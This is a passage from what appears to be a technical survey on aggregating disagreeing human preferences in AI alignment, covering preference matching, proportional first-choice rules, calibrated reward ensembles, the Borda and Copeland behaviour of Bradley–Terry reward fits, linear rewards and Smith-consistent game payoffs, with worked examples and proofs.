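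Xiao and colleagues trained on a public dataset of 112,000 comparisons. They then generated two answers to each test prompt and compared how the language model and the reward model divided probability between them. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when the two splits agree. The table compares the KL penalty with the best conditional result at each setting, where training first divides the fitted reward by τ and treats the quotient as the reward to match.

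| Model | τ | KL penalty | Conditional matching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 29% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |

In the paper's headline range of 29% to 41%, one figure comes from τ = 1 and the other from τ = 0.1. The method improved the metric at every setting, but the remaining gap is large. A model that always gave an answer to which the reward model assigned 21% probability would have a divergence of 1.57.

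Side effects also complicate the result. For Llama-2-7B at τ = 1, the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is meant to reward entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model on a narrower range of answers. The metric compares the model with a reward model rather than with people, so the experiments do not show that any group's opinions appeared in the right proportion.

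These results are from 2024, on models that were small even then. Xiao and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2025, expected larger models to benefit more but did not test this. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues cites two later methods that keep a single reward but limit how aggressively the policy optimises it, and several others that train more than one reward.

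### When no reward fits

The matching policy is built from a reward, and it is guaranteed to match people's preferences only if that reward satisfies the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a policy π gives every answer nonzero probability and matches every pair, so that π(a)/(π(a) + π(b)) = P(a over b). Setting r(y) = log π(y) then gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, so a policy can match every pair only when people's preferences follow that model. In the three-answer cycle with two-thirds majorities, for example, giving each answer a probability of one third produces a 50:50 split on every pair, whereas people split 67:33.

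Xiao and colleagues try to generalise the model by replacing exp(r) with g(r) for other increasing functions g. The result is still a Bradley–Terry model, with log g(r) as the reward, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. The regulariser they derive for it also fails in simple cases, because the derivation uses a step that works only for exponential functions. For example, with g(r) = r and two answers with rewards of 1 and 3, the target is a 25:75 split, but their formula leads to a model that always gives the second answer.

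Matching has a further problem even when Bradley–Terry holds, because it gives each wording of an answer its own share of probability. Suppose people split 51:49 between coffee and tea, and we add a second wording of the coffee answer that everyone likes equally well. The three answers now get probabilities in the ratio 51:51:49, so coffee's total rises from 51% to about 68%, though nobody has changed their mind. Random dictatorship does not have this flaw. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a way to keep fitted rewards stable when near-duplicates appear, but that would not help here, since the rewards have not changed.

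### Proportions of first choices

Kim and colleagues avoid the reward altogether. They assume that each person has a complete ranking and take the target to be w(y), the share of people who rank y first. Random dictatorship would reach this target exactly, but it needs to know people's first choices, and pairwise data do not reveal them. Compare these two populations:

- In the first, equal thirds rank the answers 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 3-1-2.
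- In the second, two thirds rank them 1-2-3 and one third ranks them 3-2-1.

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 1 to 3 and two thirds prefer 2 to 3. But first choices split evenly among the three responses in the first population, while in the second, 67% of people rank response 1 first, 33% rank 3 first and nobody ranks 2 first. Any method that uses only the pairwise percentages must treat the two populations identically.

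The percentages do limit the first choices. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to each rival, so w(y) can't exceed u(y), the smallest share that y wins against any rival. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to u(y). Here u is 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the policy is 50%, 25% and 25%. In either population, every answer's probability is at least three quarters of its share of first choices.

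With two answers, the rule reproduces the split in preferences exactly, so a 51:49 split gives 51% and 49%. For the drinks it gives 65%, 24% and 11%, close to the matching policy's 67%, 24% and 9%, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. But the number of wordings still affects the result. If people are evenly divided between two wordings of the coffee answer, coffee's total again rises from 51% to about 67%.

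Kim and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies four axioms. The two standard ones are monotonicity, which says that moving an answer up someone's ranking never lowers its probability, and Pareto efficiency, which says that an answer everyone ranks above another gets at least as much probability. The other two are new:

- Population-proportional alignment requires π(y) to be at least some positive fraction α of w(y) for every answer. The fraction may depend on the population.
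- Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under their rule, a group with share w of the population cannot push its favourite above (1 + w)/2.

Neither unpenalised reward-based training nor the Nash equilibrium satisfies the two new axioms. In one example, the population has three nearly equal groups. One group creates a cycle by misreporting its view of the other two groups' favourites, which can raise its own favourite from zero to almost all of the equilibrium's probability. The bound under the proposed rule is loose, since it would allow a group of 20% to reach 60%. The proportionality guarantee also weakens as the number of answers M grows, because no method based on pairwise data can guarantee a fraction above 2/M for every population.

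The first new axiom, population-proportional alignment, conflicts with majority rule. If people prefer one answer to another 51:49, the axiom requires the policy to give the less popular answer some probability, whereas Condorcet consistency requires it to give none. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the answer with the largest u(y), which is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

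A test of the proportional rule used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate is how often people prefer the policy's film to one chosen at random. Reward-based training had a win rate of 78% and Nash training 77%, but each gave zero probability to at least one film that some people ranked first. The proportional rule had a win rate of 60% and gave every film a probability of at least 49% of its share of first choices.

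The language-model experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared the proportional rule with direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a test with simulated preferences among ten colours, the proportional rule lowered the win rate against the original model from 86% to 62%, and the worst-served colour got only 9% of its share, up from zero. On general instructions, with two simulated groups in an 80:20 split, the differences were small. When the groups differed in whether they liked a friendly style, the worst-served group got 50% of its share instead of 38%, and the win rate barely changed. Another model classified those answers by group, which adds noise. The rule works as designed on small problems, but so far there is little evidence that it works for open-ended text.

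### Several rewards instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps rewards but uses several of them. Each reward in the ensemble has a weight and ranks all the answers. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers a and b, the total weight of the rewards that prefer a to b equals the share of people who prefer a to b. An ensemble can be calibrated even when majority preferences form a cycle. For example, three equally weighted rewards with the rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 exactly reproduce a cycle in which two-thirds of people prefer 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1.

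After training one policy for each reward, developers can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to its weight. The random draw is the closest of these to random dictatorship, except that a few constructed voters replace the real ones. As Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, it does not guarantee the right share of first choices. Kim and colleagues' two populations illustrate why.

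Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with every percentage known. For an approximately calibrated ensemble with a mean squared error of ε, a number of rewards proportional to 1/ε is enough, however many annotators there are. The training method adds rewards one at a time, fitting each new reward to the error left by the existing ones and then adjusting all the weights.

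They tested ensembles of up to eight rewards, built on the open model Llama-3-8B, on four datasets in which several annotators, human or simulated, judged each pair. Ensembles of two to four rewards were better calibrated than any single reward could be, and the gains tapered off at around six. This comparison favours the ensemble because it treats a single reward as a ranking, which predicts that every annotator prefers the same answer in a pair. A Bradley–Terry reward also predicts percentages, and the experiment does not show that an ensemble predicts them better.

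### Bad answers that a few people prefer

An objection to all of these proposals is that some minority preferences are mistakes, and others are for harmful answers. If 5% of annotators prefer an answer with a wrong drug dose, a matching model would give that answer 5% of the time. Some annotators also choose carelessly, and the model would reproduce those choices too.

Halpern and colleagues offer a partial answer. They score each reward by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen person, and prove that developers can discard extreme outliers with a limited loss of calibration. Suppose developers start with a perfectly calibrated ensemble and remove every reward that disagrees with people more than 11 times as often as the best possible reward does. The removed rewards make up at most 10% of the ensemble's weight, and the remaining ensemble has a typical calibration error of at most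 10 percentage points.

However, on contested questions even the best reward often disagrees with people, so almost no reward counts as an outlier. If the best reward disagrees 37% of the time, no reward can disagree three times as often. The score also measures how unusual a reward is, not how harmful it is. A reward that favours dangerous advice on one subject would pass if it were ordinary on most prompts, and a reward that expresses a harmless minority taste might fail.

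The better reply is to limit where matching applies. Xiao and colleagues ask for it only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. That excludes the drug dose question, but someone has to decide which prompts qualify, and neither their objective nor their experiments include that step. They trained on a general dataset, not one limited to questions of taste.

Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues than a sample of the population's views. They warn, though, that refusing too often makes a model less useful and that neutral wording can hide bias. They see the most value in proportional sampling for recommendations and for creative work such as stories and generated images, where variety is part of what people want. Even there, one reply that recommends both coffee and tea may serve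 people better than a random choice between them.

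## The case for keeping a reward model

Much of the criticism of reward-based training from supporters of both criteria concerns how developers collect labels, fit the reward and optimise against it, all of which developers can change without giving up the reward. The most serious objection is that, when people disagree, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that can pass over an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative.

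An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. The survey by Halpern and colleagues gives a short proof of the connection. Suppose the data reveal the true P(y over z) for every pair, and the fit can assign any score to any answer. Write σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), so that σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the share of people who should prefer y to z according to the Bradley–Terry model. Maximum likelihood chooses the rewards that minimise the average, over pairs, of

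−P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The derivative with respect to r(y) is proportional to the predicted share minus the actual share, averaged over the rivals z. At the best fit this is zero, so for every answer y

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z).

The right side is y's Borda score, and the left side is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. The function f is the same for every answer, and it increases with t because each of its terms does. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore always has a higher reward.

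The five people choosing a colour illustrate the problem. If red, green and blue are answers 1, 2 and 3, two people rank them 1-2-3 and three rank them 3-1-2. The table gives the share who prefer the row's answer to the column's, the row total, and the fitted reward with answer 3 set to zero.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 100% | 40% | 1.4 | 0.31 |
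| **2** | 0% | – | 40% | 0.4 | −1.24 |
| **3** | 60% | 60% | – | 1.2 | 0 |

Answer 3 wins its votes against both other answers, but answer 1 has the highest row total and so gets the highest reward. The fitted rewards imply that 58% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 3, when only 40% do. This happens because each answer gets a single reward, and the rewards are fitted to match the row totals. Everyone prefers answer 1 to answer 2, which raises answer 1's reward and therefore its predicted share against answer 3 as well.

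### When a reward can represent the majorities

Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for answers 3, 1 and 2 put every pair in the order that most of these five people prefer, so a single score can express the majority's preferences here. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. Condorcet's three equal groups produce a cycle, so no reward can match their majority preferences. If there is no cycle, some answer is unbeaten, because otherwise we could step from any answer to one that beats it until we returned to an answer already visited, which would complete a cycle. We give the unbeaten answer the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with lower rewards for the remaining answers.

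To look for cycles, it is enough to check groups of three, because any shortest cycle has exactly three members. Suppose it had more. If its third member beat its first, the first three would form a shorter cycle. If its first beat its third, dropping the second would leave a shorter cycle.

No reward can reproduce a cycle of majority preferences, whereas the five-voter example shows only that the usual way of fitting a reward can fail. Liu and colleagues argue mainly from cycles, so the strength of their case depends partly on how common cycles are. But Smith consistency requires only that the model's answers come from the Smith set, not that a reward reproduce every majority preference. A cycle among answers the model never gives therefore doesn't violate it.

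### What one score per answer offers

Halpern and colleagues point out that annotators can label so few pairs that a learned model of preferences has to generalise to new answers, new prompts and people who never labelled anything. The preference model in Nash training must do this too, but a reward model needs fewer comparisons and fewer evaluations. If people prefer a to b and b to c, a reward model predicts that they prefer a to c without any comparison of the two. That prediction is wrong whenever the three answers form a cycle. Ranking 100 candidate answers takes 100 evaluations of a reward model, but 4,950 of a model that reads two answers at a time.

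Developers can also make a reward robust to paraphrases, which cause problems for both training methods. The survey describes a fix that weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Ten paraphrases of one answer then split roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. With these weights and a small penalty on large rewards, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the fitted scores, provided that people's preferences vary smoothly across the space. This guarantee depends on a good measure of how close two answers are. The equilibrium, however, is protected only against exact copies, and a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original.

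The Borda count also has defenders. In the five-voter example, everyone ranks answer 1 first or second, but two people rank answer 3 last, so someone choosing for all five could reasonably prefer answer 1. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the compromise that no group strongly objects to, and note the usual complaint that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could help explain why trained models seem like "the safe average" even apart from deliberate safety tuning. This is plausible, but many other parts of training also push models towards caution.

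A weakness of the compromise defence is that the compromise depends on which other answers are included. Answer 1 loses its lead if answer 2 is removed. Comparisons also don't record how strongly the two people dislike answer 3, so they can't show whether choosing it would do more harm than good.

### Fitting to majority votes

Many developers process the votes before fitting the reward. According to the survey, several prominent projects replace the votes on each pair with a single label, the majority's choice. Every percentage in the table above then becomes 100% or 0%, and each row total becomes the number of contests that the answer wins. The proof for the Borda score still holds, so if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by contests won, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Answer 3 wins two contests, answer 1 wins one and answer 2 wins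 none, so the fit now puts answer 3 on top.

The top answer under this rule always lies in the Smith set. Suppose there are n answers, s of them in the Smith set. Each member beats all n − s answers outside the set, so it has at least n − s wins. An answer outside the set loses to every member, so it can beat at most the n − s − 1 other answers outside. Every member therefore has more wins than any answer outside the set. A model that is trained on majority labels and always gives the answer with the highest reward is thus Smith consistent.

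Choosing the answer with the most wins also meets the stricter standard of the uncovered set. An answer x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats, so x has at least one more win than y. A covered answer therefore never has the most wins. This rules out the misspelt answer that Smith consistency allowed, and any other answer that everyone ranks below some alternative. On this point the simpler method is stricter than the Nash equilibrium, which sometimes gives covered answers a positive probability.

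When several answers tie for the most wins, they receive equal rewards, so the KL penalty determines their relative probabilities. In the population split 42%, 33% and 25%, answers 1, 2 and 3 each win two contests. As τ goes to zero, the policy divides its probability among those three in the same proportions as the reference model. So reward-based training can produce a mixed strategy inside the Smith set, although the proportions come from the reference model rather than from people's preferences.

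The proof assumes that some finite rewards fit the labels best. None do when there is a Condorcet winner, because that answer has a label of 100% against each rival and σ never reaches 1. The same problem arises whenever the Smith set leaves out any answer. A small penalty on the squared size of the rewards repairs the proof. The condition for the best fit then adds a term proportional to r(y) to f(r(y)), and the sum still rises with r(y), so the ranking stays the same.

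A reward model can still rank the Smith set first when some pairs are sampled more often than others. The fit then no longer ranks answers by contests won, but no label favours an outsider over a member of the Smith set, so raising all the members' rewards together always improves an unpenalised fit. As long as annotators have compared every member with every outsider, training widens the gap until all the members rank above the outsiders. Training that stops early or penalises large rewards might not get that far.

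Majority labels discard the size of each majority, so a 51:49 split and a 99:1 split produce the same label. With two answers and a 51:49 split, the fitted reward gap between them grows without limit. The model would then give the minority's answer almost no probability, even with the entropy bonus that is supposed to match preferences. The majority labels that make a reward method Smith consistent therefore also prevent it from matching preferences.

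### One annotator per comparison

Jiancong Xiao, first author of the 2024 paper on preference matching, has also defended rewards by arguing that developers already use majority labels unintentionally. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why reward-based training works well in practice if it violates standard voting criteria. They observe that developers usually collect only one label per comparison. In one well-known procedure, a single annotator ranks four to nine answers to a prompt, and all the pairs come from that ranking.

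With one label per pair, every recorded preference is 100% or 0%, and a reward model fitted in the ordinary way ranks answers by the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the fit is Condorcet consistent, meaning that if the labels contain a Condorcet winner, that answer gets the highest reward. They also show that the fit recovers the whole majority ranking when there is one.

But the majority in this theorem is a majority of the labels, so the theorem does not guarantee that the fit finds the answer the population prefers. The paper defines P(a over b) as the proportion of the comparisons actually made in which a comes out ahead. With one comparison per pair, the majority is a single person's choice.

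| Labels | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 3 | 40% | Answer 1 |
| 3 beats both 1 and 2 | 36% | Answer 3 |
| 3 beats 1, but 2 beats 3 | 24% | Three-way tie |

The population's Condorcet winner ranks first without a tie only 36% of the time. If one person labels all three pairs, the fit reproduces that person's ranking, so answer 3 wins 60% of the time and answer 1 wins 40%. This procedure is random dictatorship, which is closer to preference matching than to majority rule.

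Single labels also do not stay separate in a real reward model. A neural network cannot score every prompt and answer independently, so it averages the labels from many similar prompts. If annotators disagree about similar cases, the network is in effect trained on percentages again, and its ranking moves back towards the Borda count.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a result of saving money on labels. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair take the majority vote before training the reward model, a method they call Copeland RLHF. This approximates the population's majorities, but close votes require many labels. When 60% of people prefer one answer, a majority of five random people prefers it 68% of the time. When 51% do, the majority needs roughly 6,800 labels to be right 95% of the time.

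### Criteria for the distribution that a reward produces

A fitted reward also determines a probability distribution, the matching policy. Xiao and colleagues propose three criteria for judging that distribution.

- Preference matching: if some distribution reproduces every pairwise percentage, which happens only under the Bradley–Terry model, the method must return it.
- Preference equivalence: if we exchange two answers in everyone's ranking and the result is the original set of rankings with the answers renamed, the two answers must get equal probability. In the three-answer Condorcet cycle, each answer must therefore get a third.
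- Group preference matching: divide the annotators into groups whose preferences each follow the Bradley–Terry model, find the matching distribution for each group, and average these in proportion to the size of the groups.

The paper shows that the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the first two criteria and fails group matching. However, group matching does not always define a single target, contrary to a theorem in the paper. Suppose two people rank three answers 1-2-3 and 3-2-1. Treated as one group, they split evenly on every pair, so the matching distribution gives each answer a third. Treated as two groups of one, each person contributes their favourite, so answers 1 and 3 get half each and answer 2 gets nothing. The proof assumes that a group's matching distribution is the average of its members' favourites, which is false here. Preference matching requires a third each, so it can also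 conflict with group matching.

If every group has one member, the target for each answer is the share of people who rank it first. Xiao and colleagues suggest using these shares in practice. Kim and colleagues adopt the same target, which pairwise percentages alone do not determine.

A good argument for rewards is that they can lead to almost any policy, including one arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, even though a single score cannot predict every pattern of pairwise preferences. For any target distribution p with no zero probabilities, developers can label each pair of responses a and b with p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)) instead of the raw vote. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to those labels gives the reward log p(y), up to a constant, and training on that reward with the entropy bonus then gives p. But developers have to work out the target first, and for an equilibrium that means solving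 the game.

### Rewards computed from features

So far, the fit could assign each answer its own score, but a real reward model computes scores from features, usually a pretrained language model's internal representation of the text, and uses the same weights for every answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, which they call linear social choice. A fixed list of numbers describes each answer, the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and each annotator's ranking also comes from some weighted sum of them.

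Ge and colleagues propose two properties that a reward fitted to annotators' preferences should have. Pareto optimality requires the reward to rank a above b if every annotator does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fit to return the majority's ranking whenever the majority's preferences form a ranking that a linear reward can express. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit has the first property, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear fit can violate both properties, with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a broad class of convex losses.

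Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with one annotator and three answers to explain how training could reverse a unanimous preference. In this version of their example, the annotator gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.

| Answer | Features | Annotator's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
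| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The annotator prefers c to b, but the fitted reward ranks b above c. The weights have a fixed total length, so training can only change how that length is split between the two features. Answer a differs greatly from the other two on the first feature, so the fit gives that feature nearly all the weight. Answers b and c are so similar that misordering them adds almost nothing to the loss. With several annotators, the weights need no explicit limit. When annotators disagree about a pair, any large gap between the two answers' rewards adds a lot to the loss, which keeps the weights from growing too large.

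Majority labels do not fully solve this problem. Ge and colleagues show that they restore majority consistency for linear rewards, but that no linear rule that uses only which answer wins each contest can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their own rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer with the most wins among those that some linear reward can rank there without reversing a unanimous preference. This rule is both majority consistent and Pareto optimal, and it ranks an answer first whenever most annotators do. It requires solving many small optimisation problems and assumes that a linear reward can express every annotator's ranking.

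Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible rewards can fail too, with counterexamples to both properties for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and to Pareto optimality for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their polynomial construction uses more answers as the degree rises, from eight at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. This suggests that more flexible models are harder to make fail, and nobody has shown that a large reward model makes this error on ordinary data. The same paper also gives conditions under which linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality, though majority consistency can still fail. The main condition is that the compared pairs differ by equal amounts and in every direction of the feature space equally often. Real comparisons are much less even, but developers can choose which pairs to label, so they can aim for these conditions.

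Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead accept that a linear reward may be unable to satisfy the properties and measure how far it falls short. They add a separate correction to each answer's score and use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. Because the corrections are useless for answers that annotators have not seen, a second program also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong without them, so that developers can use that part alone.

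They tested it on 500 questions from a deliberation experiment in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on each question. The linear part of the second program reversed 1.4% of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.5% for a linear Bradley–Terry fit. Among unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.4% and 2.2%. These are error rates on the comparisons used to fit the methods, and the new method minimises something close to the number of such errors. With 768 features for 2,000 statements, it could also easily overfit. The result shows that linear rewards can agree with majorities far more often than the usual fit does, but the more important test is how well the method ranks new answers.

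Adding features also has a limit as a remedy. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that make different answers look the same, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce. Suppose three answers form a preference cycle with two-thirds majorities, and their features are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish answers 1 and 3, so it must predict an even split where people split 67:33. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three, but no scores it assigns can reproduce the cycle.

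Dong and colleagues argue that richer features reduce the first part and increase the second, so an intermediate number of features can be best. In their experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. However, a reward model can always ignore extra features, so adding them cannot make the best possible fit worse. In the three-answer example, the best reward scores all the answers equally in both cases, and the total loss is the same. Where more features did increase the loss, the cause must be how the reward was fitted or constrained. Better training or more data might solve that problem, whereas no set of features can remove a cycle in what people prefer.

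## Which game payoffs keep the answer inside the Smith set

A game can handle a cycle that no single reward can represent, but whoever sets up the game also has to choose its payoff. Nash training pays a policy the share of people who prefer its answer. Shi and colleagues apply a function Ψ to that share first, and study the game

max over π, min over π′, of E[Ψ(P(y over y′))],

with y drawn from the trained policy π and y′ from the rival π′. Setting Ψ(t) = t gives back the basic game. Earlier work on training without a game had also applied a function to the preference, but only functions that never decrease. Shi and colleagues allow any function, even a random one.

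In practice, training uses a neural network's estimates of the preferences instead of the true ones, and the estimation errors act like a Ψ that nobody chose. Knowing which functions Ψ keep the answer inside the Smith set therefore helps identify which errors are harmless.

The rival's payoff is always the negative of the trained policy's, so the game is zero-sum for every Ψ, but it may not be symmetric. If a 90:10 win raises the trained policy's payoff less than a 10:90 loss lowers it, the two players have different payoff functions and can have different equilibrium policies. The results below concern the trained policy, since users never interact with the rival. Adding a constant to Ψ doesn't change the equilibrium policies, so only differences from Ψ(1/2), the payoff of an even contest, matter.

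### Three conditions

- The game is Condorcet consistent if and only if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2. Winning a majority must pay at least as much as an even contest, and losing one must pay less.
- A Condorcet-consistent game always gives a mixed strategy when there is no Condorcet winner if and only if, in addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t. A win and the matching loss must together pay at least as much as two even contests.
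- The game is Smith consistent if and only if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2. A win must gain exactly what the matching loss costs.

The results on mixing and on the Smith set assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2, so a nearly even contest has nearly the same payoff as an even one. All three results assume no ties.

If there is a Condorcet winner w, the Condorcet condition is enough to ensure that an equilibrium policy always gives w. Always giving w earns at least Ψ(1/2) against any rival. Every other policy earns less than Ψ(1/2) against a rival that always gives w, because every other answer loses to w. The condition is also necessary. With just two answers, any other Ψ allows some split of preferences where an equilibrium policy gives the minority's answer at least some of the time.

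If the payoffs for a win and the matching loss sum to at least 2Ψ(1/2), the trained policy must mix answers at equilibrium when there is no Condorcet winner. Under this payoff condition, any policy has an expected payoff of at least Ψ(1/2) against a copy of itself, so the trained policy can get at least that much by copying its rival. A policy that always gives one answer cannot guarantee that much, because without a Condorcet winner the rival can always give an answer that beats it.

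The table applies the conditions to four payoffs, with a 90:10 contest as the example.

| Payoff Ψ(t) | Ψ(0.9) + Ψ(0.1) | 2Ψ(1/2) | Condorcet consistent | Mixes when there is no Condorcet winner | Smith consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| √t | 1.26 | 1.41 | yes | no | no |
| t² | 0.82 | 0.50 | yes | yes | no |
| log(t/(1 − t)) | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

The square root and the square both increase with t, so they preserve the order of any two preferences, but they break Smith consistency in opposite ways.

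### A square root can pick the answer that loses every vote

Suppose answers 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle in which each beats the next 90:10, and answer 4 loses 45:55 to each of them. The Smith set is {1, 2, 3}. With Ψ(t) = √t, the payoffs to the row answer against the column answer are as follows.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| **2** | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
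| **3** | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| **4** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

If the rival gives answers 1, 2 and 3 a third of the time each, every answer in the cycle averages 0.657 against it, while answer 4 earns 0.671. Always giving answer 4 earns at least 0.671 against any rival. Any policy that sometimes gives an answer from the cycle earns less than 0.671 against this rival, so the only equilibrium policy always gives answer 4, even though that answer loses a majority vote against each of the others.

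This happens because the square root is concave. A rise from 50% to 90% adds 0.24 to the payoff, while a fall from 50% to 10% removes 0.39. The policy therefore behaves like a risk-averse gambler, who prefers a sure narrow loss to an even chance of a big win or a big loss.

A game that breaks the condition doesn't fail on every prompt. With 90:10 majorities in the cycle, the square-root game gives answer 4 only if that answer wins at least 43.2% of comparisons with each member of the cycle. In the population split 42%, 33% and 25%, where the majorities in the cycle are 58% to 75% and answer 4 wins 42%, the game never gives answer 4.

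But some failure always exists when Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is below 2Ψ(1/2) for some t. If each majority in the cycle is t, its members average less than Ψ(1/2) against an even mixture of themselves. Since Ψ is continuous at 1/2, a fourth answer that loses narrowly enough to each of them earns more than that average against the same mixture, and the equilibrium policy gives only that answer. Mixing and Smith consistency therefore both require Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t.

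### A square can let in a lower cycle

Suppose Ψ(t) = t² and there are six answers in two cycles of three. Each answer beats the next in its own cycle 90:10, and every answer in the upper cycle beats every answer in the lower cycle 55:45, so the Smith set is the upper cycle.

If both players spread their probability evenly within whichever cycle they choose, only the choice of cycle matters. The table gives the trained policy's average payoff.

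| | Rival uses upper | Rival uses lower |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy uses upper** | 0.357 | 0.3025 |
| **Policy uses lower** | 0.2025 | 0.357 |

The policy does best when it chooses from the same cycle as the rival. Its average payoff is then (0.81 + 0.01 + 0.25)/3 = 0.357, compared with the 0.3025 it gets when it beats the lower cycle 55:45. The rival therefore does better by choosing from a different cycle. If the policy always used the upper cycle, the rival would always use the lower one and limit the policy's payoff to 0.3025.

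The policy does better by being less predictable. Let p be the probability that it uses the upper cycle. The rival's two options are equally good when

0.357p + 0.2025(1 − p) = 0.3025p + 0.357(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.74 and a guaranteed payoff of 0.317. The model therefore gives answers from the lower cycle 26% of the time, although a majority prefers every upper answer to every lower one. No equilibrium of this game avoids the problem. A rival that spreads evenly over one cycle makes the payoff depend only on p, and only p = 0.74 secures 0.317 against both such rivals.

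The square payoff rewards risk, whereas the square root penalizes it. With the square, the lower cycle drops out of the equilibrium once the upper cycle beats it with probability at least 59.7%, because beating it then has a payoff of at least 0.357. But whenever Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is above 2Ψ(1/2) for some t, continuity again guarantees a margin small enough for the lower cycle to enter the equilibrium. Together with the square-root construction, this leaves only payoffs for which a win gains exactly as much, relative to a tie, as the matching loss loses.

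### Why a balanced payoff is enough

For the converse, let g(a, b) = Ψ(P(a over b)) − Ψ(1/2). Under the Smith condition, g is antisymmetric, meaning g(a, b) = −g(b, a), and g(a, b) is positive whenever a beats b. Any policy therefore scores 0 on average against itself, and an equilibrium policy must score at least 0 on average against every other policy.

The rest of the proof is the same as for the basic payoff, with 0 in place of 1/2. A rival that copies the policy but drops the answers outside the Smith set has an average payoff of 0 against the policy's answers inside the set and a positive payoff against those outside. So no equilibrium policy gives an answer outside the set.

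Many functions meet the condition. For t < 1/2, we can choose any values of Ψ(t) below Ψ(1/2), then set Ψ(t) = 2Ψ(1/2) − Ψ(1 − t) for t > 1/2. Ψ doesn't have to be increasing, so a payoff that penalized losing 45:55 more than losing 10:90 would pass. If Ψ is increasing, the game also keeps the basic game's guarantee that the model never gives an answer everyone ranks below some other answer.

### Log-odds and win/lose payoffs

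The log-odds payoff, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), meets the condition because swapping t and 1 − t flips its sign. It also connects the game to reward-based training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that people prefer y to y′ are exactly r(y) − r(y′), so the game becomes

max over π, min over π′, of E[r(y)] − E[r(y′)].

The rival's answer only subtracts an amount that the policy can't affect, so the policy maximises its expected reward. If each player also has a KL penalty, the policy maximises the penalised objective of reward-based training, with the same τ.

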